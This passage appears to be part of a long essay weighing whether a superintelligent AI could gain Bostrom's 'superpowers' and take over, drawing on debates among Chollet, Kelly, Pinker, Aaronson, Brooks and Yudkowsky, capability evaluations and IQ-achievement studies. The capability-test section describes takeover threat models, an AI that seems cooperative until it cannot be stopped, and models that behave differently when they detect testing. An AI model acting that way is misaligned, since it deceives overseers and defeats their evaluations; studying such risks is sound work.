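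The breadth premise is much more likely to hold in the deep world, where a system that became superhuman at technology research would probably improve at strategy too. In the contingent world, Bostrom's lopsided engineering AI could realistically exist, though a rich enough developer could still pay to develop all six skills one by one. The benchmarks provide little evidence about all six skills together, since none of the twelve tests with the most weight in Epoch AI's common factor measures whether a system can persuade people. A strong common factor also doesn't show how far skills can rise, only that they rise together.

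### The no-free-lunch theorem

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He based this on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which, in his wording, no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.

A small search problem shows why the theorem is true. Each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens one box at a time, never the same one twice, and stops at the first coin or when no boxes are left. Suppose she works from left to right. In four of the eight arrangements, the first box holds a coin. In two, she finds a coin in the second box, and in one, in the third. In the last arrangement there are no coins, and she opens all three boxes. Over all eight arrangements she opens (4 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 3)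 + (1 × 3) = 14 boxes, an average of 1.75.

Working from right to left gives the same average. Choosing the next box based on what she has found does not help either. If the left box is empty, four arrangements remain. The middle and right boxes each hold a coin in two of them, so she has no reason to prefer either. Every method averages 1.75, including choosing at random.

But this result depends on counting all eight arrangements equally. When the world has a pattern, some methods are better than others. Suppose whoever hides the coins never leaves one without another coin in the next box. Only three arrangements are possible: coins in the left two boxes, in the right two, or in all three. A searcher who starts in the middle always finds a coin in the first box, while one who starts on the left needs an average of 1.33 boxes.

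In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If every frequency of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). In effect, the rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record. After four heads and no tails, the chance of another head is 5/6.

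A predictor that instead treats every *sequence* of tosses as equally likely, as the theorem assumes, can never learn anything from the tosses. Even after a thousand heads in a row, it would still put the chance of tails at 1/2, because it treats a thousand heads followed by a tail as just as likely as a thousand and one heads.

Yudkowsky uses the coin to show that generality comes in degrees. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and useless for one that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. Laplace's rule works for both, and after a couple of hundred tosses it predicts the first coin about as well as the rule made for it. A person can also notice a repeating pattern such as head, tail, tail, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. Above the person, Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that allows for every pattern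 a computer program could generate and favours the simplest.

The theorem therefore fails as an argument against superintelligence, since nothing on Bostrom's list requires a machine to succeed in every conceivable universe, only in this one. Chollet also gave the example of a human brain in an octopus's body, which might not survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky answers that people, unlike octopuses, have learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon. His ladder of predictors shows that a predictor can be more general than a human, but not that engineers can build one far up the ladder, since no ordinary computer could run the method at the top.

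### Specialists, generalists and the cost of imitation

Kelly bases his case for specialists on the engineering maxim "You cannot optimize every dimension." A Swiss army knife does many jobs passably but none very well, and he expects a general-purpose mind to lose to specialised ones in the same way. The maxim holds to some extent for the coin predictors. The rule built for a 73 per cent coin beats Laplace's rule at first, but its advantage almost vanishes as the tosses accumulate.

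The record of AI is mixed. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. But Epoch AI notes that early large language models, trained on fairly unselected web text, overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. Any trade-off between generality and specialised skill is also most severe between systems with equal resources, so a generalist with a thousand times a specialist's computing power might beat it at its own specialty.

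If Kelly is right that the best dedicated hacking program will always beat the best general AI at hacking, a general AI trying to break into a bank could still run the dedicated program, as people do. Krakauer says current models already outsource some of their reasoning to tools. But the bank could also run a dedicated program for its defence, and on Kelly's assumption the general AI would have no better program of its own. So if specialists really are superior, that is a better argument against the competition premise than against breadth.

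Kelly also doubts that anyone can cheaply reproduce human thought in silicon. Computer scientists hold that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, but this assumes unlimited memory and time. In practice, two very different machines will not run the same process equally fast. Kelly concludes that very human-like thought needs very human-like tissue, and that producing it artificially would cost more than having a child. If so, MIRI's imaginary community of AI scientists, who think like human ones but a million times faster, may be impossible to build. That would remove one route to superintelligence, but it would not rule out machines that get the same results by other means. Kelly expects such machines and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

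### How close people are to a limit

Kelly argues that intelligence must be finite, since temperature, space and speed all are, and asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" But a limit can be far above human ability, as his own example of speed shows. Nothing travels faster than light, but light is about 30 million times faster than a sprinter. Yudkowsky calls reasoning like Kelly's "bounded, therefore harmless", and remarks that a supernova is not infinitely hot either.

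Aaronson offers an answer to Kelly's question. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all restricted the size of the human brain. Evolution also selected it only for abilities that helped our ancestors survive, which did not include algebraic number theory. Aaronson therefore sees no reason to think that the brain is anywhere near what physics allows. Yudkowsky adds the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games and, after three days of playing against itself, surpassed everything people had discovered about the game. The best human players had evidently been a long way from the limit. This may not carry over to diplomacy, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play it against itself millions of times.

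Chollet has since developed a more interesting argument for a limit. It starts from the view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 practice games and the other after a million. They are equally skilled, but on this definition the first is far more intelligent.

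In March 2026 Chollet concluded from this that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter, Noahpinion. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because at some point the ball is so nearly round that further work hardly matters. He accepted that clever people are not quite at the optimum. Machines will also think faster and have unlimited memory, he wrote, but people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

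It is reasonable to expect some such limit, since no learner can extract more information from its data than the data contain. But Bostrom's superpowers are skills, and the outcome of a contest depends on how skilled the opponent is, however inefficiently it learned. A program that needs a million practice games to reach a given skill is as hard to beat as one that needs a hundred, if it can play them overnight. Chollet's limit would protect people best where practice is slow or scarce, as in wars and elections, because there a machine could not make up for inefficient learning with more data.

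Chollet's remark about tools is the weakest part of his argument. In the blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only roughly seven at a time. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on thousands of simultaneous interactions. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is itself an external tool that people built and use. That reply works only while the tools serve their owners, which Bostrom's scenario puts in doubt. Towell also turns the no-free-lunch theorem against Chollet. A method can be optimal only for a particular set of problems, so a brain close to optimal for our ancestors' problems might be far from optimal for protein chemistry.

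Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the limits of intelligence depend on the task. They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI could far outperform people, as it does at chess. In many others, chance makes some errors unavoidable, and trained people are already close to the lowest possible error rate. Nobody, however clever, can predict the roll of a fair die correctly more than one time in six on average. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

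If they are right, the strategizing superpower is doubtful, because it consists partly of forecasting. Hacking is different because software flaws already exist, and a better searcher can find ones that everyone else has missed. So a limit near the human level might hold for some superpowers on Bostrom's list but not for others.

Smith takes the possibility of a limit seriously, and suggested it himself a year before Chollet's posts, but he thinks machines could still transform the economy. They can be copied wherever there are computers to run them. They might also exploit regularities too complex for any person to grasp or explain, as he thinks language models already do with human speech. Both points imply that the total ability of machines could keep growing even if individual minds stopped improving.

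### Whether AI is improving exponentially

One claim about intelligence in Kelly's essay can be tested against later data. He wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" that AI was improving exponentially on any measure, by which he meant doubling at some regular interval. He said only the inputs were growing that way. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil answered that AI advances level by level, and each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity.

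Kelly's claim is out of date as a statement about every possible measure, because at least one now doubles regularly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

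A doubling on one measure of AI capability does not show that intelligence itself is doubling. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that the shape of progress depends on the measure used. Progress curves upwards on METR's chart but is roughly straight on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He considers these essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, just as the series 2, 4, 8, 16 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4 if one plots the number of doublings.

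Neither axis has a natural unit. In its index, Epoch AI assumes that a model's benchmark score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. With α set to 1, a rise in score from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. Those distances come from the curve Epoch AI chose, and Lewis notes that other curves fit the scores just as well.

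Time horizons are measured in units of time, but equal increases in horizon probably do not represent equal gains in capability. METR's January table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one release would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined, which Lewis treats as a reason to doubt the proportionality.

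Without a valid scale, nobody can show whether AI is improving exponentially. This weakens Kelly's claim that AI is "clearly not increasing exponentially", which he made while also asserting that no such scale exists. Contests are an exception, as Lewis points out, because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning at chess. For strategy, persuasion and hacking, Bostrom's standard is the people a system has to beat, so the relevant measurement is how often it beats them. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's time horizon measures that.

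## Whether "superpower" names a mechanism or only a result

Bostrom defines each superpower by what a system can achieve and whom it can beat. He leaves open how a machine would do it, so different methods can count as the same superpower. In *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant pointed out that an AI with enough money, whether from hacking or commerce, could get human researchers to improve it. But a writer can also describe results that no machine could ever produce. Pinker and Brooks both complain that people credit superintelligence with abilities simply by naming them, and the complaint also applies to Bostrom's list.

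### Pinker's request for a mechanism

Pinker argued the point in June 2022, in an essay that opens Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). He found most definitions of artificial general intelligence either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" undefined. He defined intelligence, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel later did, as the use of information to reach goals, so nobody can call a strategy intelligent without knowing the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy may be clever under professional rules but stupid under college rules, or if the team wants to lose. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will produce "just better and better gadgets".

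Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He argued that if the brain works by computation, a neuron-by-neuron simulation would be enough, so such a machine is possible in principle and only the engineering is in doubt. He then added fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, along with thousands of copies, and suggested that they would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth. He granted that their power over the physical world would still be limited, because the fast Einstein would have to wait a very long time, by its own clock, for people to carry out the experiments it proposed.

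The example of a fast Einstein does supply a mechanism, and one that is known to work. Pinker answered that it was the wrong kind of mechanism to support the conclusion. Einstein was not outstanding at everything. In the early 1950s he held that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Pinker doubted that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds instead of years. Of the superpowers on Bostrom's list, a fast Einstein might be superhuman at technology research but no better than before at strategy.

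Pinker also argued that speed helps little with problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, and that a scientist who tries them all can reach a complexity of 40 in a lifetime. A thousandfold speedup raises that to about 50, because ten doublings make 1,024, so a true theory with a complexity of 100 stays out of reach. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the machine in his example already has Einstein's talent for ignoring nearly all the wrong theories, in addition to the speedup.

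Aaronson is right about the example, but it doesn't show what the machine would discover after relativity. Davis, commenting on the exchange, imagined a conservative scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms. At a thousand times the speed, he would probably write thousands of mediocre papers and make no great discovery, though his IQ might be as high as Einstein's. Davis therefore doubted that speed has much to do with genius. Aaronson had already conceded that Einstein might not have achieved much more in a thousand years than he did in one lifetime, but thought this was a radical view to adopt without argument.

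### The comic-book analogy

Pinker gave his best-known version of the objection a month later, in the second round that Aaronson published. He argued that defining "superpower" as flight, superhuman strength, X-ray vision and near-invulnerability doesn't show that some advanced physiology produces them, even if anyone would recognise a being who had them all. Steroids make people faster and stronger, but no dose will turn an athlete into Superman. Some machines fly and others produce X-ray images, but each uses its own technology, and calling these abilities superpowers doesn't help anyone understand how the machines work.

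The analogy is a stronger objection to the idea that all the powers have a single source than to each power individually. People already hack, persuade, plan and invent, some of them far better than others, whereas nobody has even slight X-ray vision. An engineer trying to build a machine that hacks better knows that the task is possible and can measure progress. But the analogy does show that being able to describe an ability "far beyond the human level" is no evidence that anyone can build a machine with it.

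Aaronson replied by separating whether superintelligence is a coherent concept from whether it is physically possible. He calls a concept coherent if people could recognise an instance of it. A perpetual motion machine passes this test, although physics forbids it, while a square circle fails. Pinker had earlier seemed to say that nobody could recognise a superintelligence, and now seemed to say only that nobody could build one. Aaronson defined superintelligence by degree, as a mind that exceeds von Neumann in understanding as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He saw no reason to think that the physical world rules out such a mind. He added that people a few centuries ago would have said that we have superpowers, since we can summon any of several billion people onto a small screen.

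Pinker did not accept recognition as a test, because he could equally claim he would recognise a square circle if he saw one. His more practical answer was that a technology may be physically possible but very hard to make and hardly worth having, like the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that forecasters promised in the 1960s. Driving has a simple goal and only three controls, and many companies had invested heavily in automating it, yet in 2022 he thought machines were still years if not decades from surpassing people at it. The successes so far had come from engineers working on that one problem. Aaronson thought this was mostly a disagreement about timing, and said the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, seemed very close to human drivers in safety.

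Both men can find support in later events. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Waymo had a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. But *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes three groups of people who help the cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers, remote staff instruct cars that can't handle a dead traffic light to ignore it, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. Waymo's cars also came from years of work specifically on driving, as Pinker expected.

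Language models fit his view less well. In 2022 he described GPT-3 as a device for extrapolating text and wrote that nobody was using it for emails, articles or legal briefs except to show off what it could do. Brooks (2026) mentions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that lawyers write briefs and judges write opinions with such models, sometimes citing invented precedents. The models do this work unreliably, but nobody had to build a separate gadget for it.

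A more direct answer to Pinker would name the mental processes a machine could improve. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attempts this by reviewing research on human experts. It identifies mental simulation and pattern recognition as two main components of expertise and argues that AI could improve on people at both, though it accepts that prediction has real limits. This is the kind of claim Pinker wanted, because researchers can check whether a program simulates events further ahead, or recognises more patterns, than an expert does.

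### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks criticises predictions about AI more broadly in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He introduces one of the seven errors with Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Brooks imagines bringing Isaac Newton to the present day and handing him an iPhone in the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge. The phone plays a film and church music, and displays Newton's annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton would be unable to explain the device, because although he had split white light with a prism, he never separated chemistry from alchemy and lived a century before Michael Faraday.

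Brooks imagines Newton looking at a modern phone, with no idea what it could not do. A prism works forever, so Newton might expect the same of the phone, not knowing that it needs charging. Because it gives light without fire, he might think it could also turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people are in the same position with artificial general intelligence. Nobody knows how to build it, so nobody knows its limits, and when he expresses doubts, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He objects that no observation could ever refute such a claim, and calls it faith rather than science.

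Newton's ignorance would also make him a poor judge of what the phone could not do. He might wrongly declare it impossible to use the phone to talk to someone in another country. Brooks partly acknowledges this problem when he quotes another of Clarke's laws, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and says that he should probably be wary of this himself. His argument supports uncertainty about a superintelligence's abilities more than disbelief in them.

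Two of the other errors Brooks describes concern how people judge existing systems. It is sensible to ask a stranger who gives good directions in a foreign city how to pay on the bus, and a person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can surely also say whether anyone can eat a Frisbee. Brooks argues that people wrongly make the same inference about machines, whose performance at one task does not bring the general competence that a person would have. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) gives the example of chess programs, which beat every human player but could not explain why a type of move was good, or teach it to anyone. Brooks compared fears of runaway AI to seeing a more efficient petrol engine and expecting a warp drive.

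The other error comes from what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which have many meanings packed into them. Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune or learning one's way around a city, so news that a machine has "learned" something may suggest far more than it did. The names on Bostrom's list are suitcase words too. "Hacking" covers finding a flaw in a program and staying hidden from the people who defend the network. "Social manipulation" covers writing a persuasive letter and holding together a coalition of people who distrust one another. A system may do one of these very well and the other very badly.

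Some of Brooks's evidence is out of date. In 2017 he wrote that image-labelling computers had no chance of answering his questions about Frisbees, but chatbots that accept images now answer such questions easily. His distinction between performance and competence still applies. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks recalls that he first used ChatGPT to get help with a program on Apple's M1 chips, which were then new. It gave him detailed instructions that used library functions with names perfectly in Apple's usual style, but the functions did not exist. He adds that specialised coding assistants have since improved rapidly and no longer give him this problem.

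### An air conditioner in 1517

Yudkowsky defends the idea of abilities that nobody can yet explain. Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky calls this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. He then imagines showing somebody in 1517 the design of an air conditioner, which compresses a gas to heat it, lets that heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand and cool. Nobody in 1517 knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas, so a reader of the plans could not recognise them as a good way to cool a house until the machine was running.

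People may be unable to recognise a superintelligence's methods as solutions even if someone describes them in advance. Yudkowsky calls this "strong cognitive uncontainability". It is a good reply to the argument that a machine could not do something because no human can think of a way to do it, but it does much less to show that a machine could do it. A reader in 1517 who was shown plans for a real modern invention and for a perpetual motion machine would have been equally baffled by both, and unable to tell which would work.

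The example supports part of Brooks's charge, but it also suggests a way to answer the rest. Yudkowsky says that the reader cannot recognise the solution before observing the outcome. Afterwards, anyone can feel whether the room is colder. Someone who has no idea how the machine works can therefore still falsify the claim that it will cool the room by tomorrow. The claim that a superintelligence would find a way round any obstacle cannot be falsified, because its defender can answer every failed method by supposing another that nobody has thought of. Bostrom's advice not to dwell on the details of his takeover scenario has the same weakness, since readers cannot check a plan that nobody has described.

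Known physics limits what unknown methods can achieve. An engineer who has never heard of a particular cooling system can be confident that it needs energy to run. A claim about superintelligence is easier to test when it specifies the task, the resources, the time available and the opponents.

### From the list to capability tests

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues took a large step towards such claims in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). The researchers, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, proposed that developers test AI models for nine dangerous capabilities. They used "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of society. All but two of Bostrom's skills have a close counterpart among the nine, and those two have a partial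 one.

| Bostrom's superpower | Nearest capabilities in the 2023 list | Examples of what a model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI development | Build new AI systems; adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks |
| Strategizing | Long-horizon planning; political strategy | Change a plan when an adversary interferes; score highly in forecasting competitions |
| Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception | Talk people into acts they would otherwise refuse; keep a lie consistent |
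| Hacking | Cyber-offence | Find and exploit a flaw, then avoid detection |
| Technology research | Weapons acquisition (in part) | Make discoveries that lead to new weapons |
| Economic productivity | Self-proliferation (in part) | Earn money and spend it on cloud computing to run more AI systems |

The ninth capability, situational awareness, has no counterpart on Bostrom's list. It includes a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, being tested or in real use. A model with this ability could behave differently in each case, which would make tests of the other capabilities less trustworthy. Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI seems cooperative until people can no longer stop it, depends on something similar.

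The standard has changed more than the skills have. For technology research, Bostrom requires a system to exceed the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Under the 2023 definition, a model meets the standard for weapons acquisition if it gives usable instructions for making a biological weapon. The lower standard makes sense for Shevlane and colleagues because they were interested in disasters well short of world domination. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals itself. They also noted that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply a capability the model lacks. An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe may therefore not need the breadth premise.

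By 2026 developers had turned some of these capabilities into thresholds, levels of ability at which they tighten their safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) identifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Developers sometimes assign a level as a precaution rather than on measurement alone, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability. A model could cross every such threshold and still have no superpower by Bostrom's definition.

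### What a successful test establishes

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, a machine can do that task under those conditions. This settles Pinker's question of physical possibility for that task, even if nobody understands the mechanism. A failure proves less because, as Shevlane and colleagues point out, users may discover new ways of prompting a model after its release, and it may then complete a task it failed in the laboratory.

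Even a perfect score leaves much doubt about longer plans. A model that succeeds in ten attempts out of ten might still have a true success rate of only 74 per cent, since a model with that rate would get ten successes in a row about one time in twenty. If a plan needs 20 such steps, each independent and with no retries, a 74 per cent rate per step gives it roughly one chance in 400. At 99 per cent per step, the same plan works about 82 per cent of the time. Ten attempts cannot reliably distinguish these two models. The difference matters less when an AI can try many times, as in stealing from a thousand bank accounts, than when it gets only one attempt, as in a coup.

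Brooks's distinction raises a further doubt, because a test measures performance, but the threat people infer from it often depends on competence. Someone has to check separately whether success in a simulated negotiation carries over to a real one, where the other side can walk out, lie or call the police.

However, an attacker does not always need competence in Brooks's sense. A chess program can win without being able to explain its moves, and a program can steal a bank's money without any understanding of what a bank is. Brooks's distinction matters most when a plan runs into situations that nobody has tested, which political plans usually do but a narrow attack on a known kind of software may not.

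Capability tests also don't cover everything that determines whether skill leads to power. Shevlane and colleagues leave out what they call structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with wider social, political and economic forces. They explain that testing a model reveals less about these risks because so much depends on factors outside it. Those factors include the armies, laws and rival firms in the competition premise.

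### Brooks's forecasts and the pace of deployment

Brooks has at least made his own scepticism testable. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In the January 2026 review, Brooks judges that they have held up pretty well but were overall a little too optimistic. For example, he had hoped that by 2025 a laboratory might demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, but none had. He had also predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, based on work already in print. Language models fitted that prediction, though he says he had no idea they would be the ones to do so.

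This record is only weak evidence about superpowers. Most of the predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they come true if a technology arrives late or never. Most also concern machines that have to move around in the physical world. Hardly any would have come out differently if a system had become superhuman at hacking or persuasion.

Brooks's writing on deployment bears more directly on Bostrom's economic productivity superpower and on the speed premise. In the August 2026 essay, Brooks argues that people confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can spread within a year. Widespread use takes about twenty years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the world economy has taken over fifty years of continuous use at scale, as with domestic electricity.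 *Deployment at scale takes decades* gives an example from Brooks's own research, which took thirty years to start becoming practical. In 2017 he described factories whose basic control technology dated from 1968. One large manufacturer of this equipment told him it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

These delays would limit a system that has to sell its services to cautious customers more than one that breaks into their computers. Brooks himself says that extra copies of software cost nothing to make if the machines to run them already exist. Much of the twenty-year delay comes from people waiting to see how a program works for others, or not wanting to change how they do business. An intruding program does not depend on those decisions, although anything it needs built still has to pass through factories and supply chains.

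A reader of the August essay suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, perhaps to ten years in the age of generative AI. Brooks replied that everybody in his examples had also believed their time was different. The warning is reasonable, but he offered no measurement of whether the cycles have changed. His January scorecard includes one exception he did not foresee. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions, and 582 times in total eight years later. He calculates this as growth of 38 per cent a year, which he calls a very high rate for any complex technology.

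## What exceptionally intelligent people do and do not achieve

Researchers can test the power premise without forecasting AI by comparing the careers of people who differ in intelligence. If a large gain in cognitive skill brings a large gain in power, the most intelligent people should have far more power than everyone else. Sweden and Finland have useful data because for decades their armed forces tested most young men, and researchers can match the scores to later jobs and earnings.

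Chollet said in a 2017 essay that ordinary experience had already settled the matter. The essay argued against an intelligence explosion, the idea that a machine could keep improving itself until it far surpassed human intelligence.

### Chollet's argument from people with very high IQs

His reasoning has four steps:

1. If the brain were the deciding factor in a person's power to solve problems, people with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world.
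2. They do neither.
3. So something other than the brain limits them. Chollet names the environment, which for people includes their whole civilisation.
4. An AI with a superhuman brain would meet the same limit. In a human body in the modern world, it would probably develop no greater abilities than a clever person.

The first two steps show only that the brain does not decide everything, which Chollet's opponents hardly dispute. In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky says he knows of no major technical writer in the field who thinks problem-solving can work independently of circumstances. The third step is weaker, because the environment may not be what stops the cleverest people from ruling the world. They may be only slightly cleverer than their rivals, in which case a much cleverer machine might not meet the same limit.

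Chollet does have evidence that the environment matters. He writes that children who grow up without human contact can no longer acquire language when they return to society. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have learned a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never seen writing. He concludes that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and scientific institutions, and that each brain is one module in a much larger system.

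Applied to AI, Chollet's argument is stronger for skills that depend on other people's cooperation than for skills that depend on stored knowledge. A machine can copy books, proofs and software, but not a court, an army or a chip factory, which exist only as long as many people keep turning up for work.

He also observes, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed a greater intelligence on its own. He expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, but thinks that such an AI will be no more able than a person to create a better one by itself. However, an AI that runs in thousands of copies is more like a company, which can build an airliner even though no single person could.

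### Whether the benefits of intelligence level off

Chollet also wrote that there was no evidence that a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact in their field than a person with an IQ of 130. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 scores at least 130 and about one in 650,000 scores at least 170, so a study of 50,000 people would probably include nobody with a score that high.

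Hardly any study could detect a difference in achievement between people with IQs of 130 and 170, so the lack of evidence for one gives little reason to conclude that none exists. Researchers can test the more modest claim that extra intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Depending on the outcome, ability accounted on average for between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation, equivalent to correlations of about 0.04 to 0.5. Most of the relationships were either roughly linear or close to zero. Allowing for a threshold explained less than 1 per cent more of the variation, and the thresholds found in one sample did not reappear in the others.

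The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the 1970s, gave children of about 12 a test designed for university applicants and followed the most talented into adulthood. Even within the top 1 per cent for their age, higher scorers went on to earn more doctorates and patents. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites a similar pattern in Finland, where about 7 per cent of men with the top score on a test of visual reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median.

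These results count against the idea that achievement plateaus at an IQ of 120 or 130, but they concern degrees, patents and salaries, all of which fall far short of controlling a country.

### Top earners and chief executives

Other researchers measure the cognitive ability of successful people. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the conscription test scores of 59,000 Swedish men to their later wages. Ability rose with wages over most of the range. Above €60,000 a year it levelled off at one standard deviation above average, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament (the group in the study closest to political power) were unrelated to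 their cognitive ability.

The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, examined more than 350,000 men in Finland and as many in Norway, and found that ability rose most steeply with earnings among the highest earners. According to the abstract, which the economist Cowen (2024) reproduced in *IQ matters more at the very top*, the top 1 per cent scored on average one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. In his earlier note on Finland, Terviö called the discrepancy with Sweden a mystery. He had considered whether the two countries' tests differed, whether future top earners in Sweden tried less hard at theirs, and whether the countries separated wages from capital income differently.

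Even if the Swedish plateau is real, extra intelligence may still help people to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has 1,000 brilliant people and 20,000 fairly clever ones, and that 10 per cent of the brilliant and 2 per cent of the fairly clever get a top job. The brilliant are five times as likely to get one, but the fairly clever still hold 400 of the 500 top jobs because there are so many more of them.

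Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a related model by Denrell and Liu, in which each success makes the next one more likely. Many of the most successful people are then lucky and only moderately skilled, and the top group can be less skilled on average than the people just below it.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) uses data on 1.3 million Swedish men tested at 18, about 26,000 of whom later ran companies. Psychologists also interviewed the conscripts and rated their "noncognitive ability", which includes qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The table compares the median chief executive of a large company (assets of at least $1.3 billion) with the rest of the population. The weights come from a statistical model of who becomes a chief executive.

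| Measure | Share of the population below him | Weight in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% | 58% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |
| All three combined | 95% | – |
| Pay | 99.9% | – |

These men stand out much more for their pay than for their ability. They earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after the researchers allowed for the three traits. For each of them, there were more than 100 men in lower-level management whose traits were at least as good as the median chief executive's. Among chief executives generally, the traits accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in pay and company size for 39 per cent.

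Yet Adams and colleagues found no level of cognitive ability above which pay stopped rising. The logarithm of pay rose in a nearly straight line with ability, even among top scorers split into groups of about 1 per cent of the population each. Each extra point of ability therefore multiplied pay by roughly the same factor, so the gain in money grew with each point.

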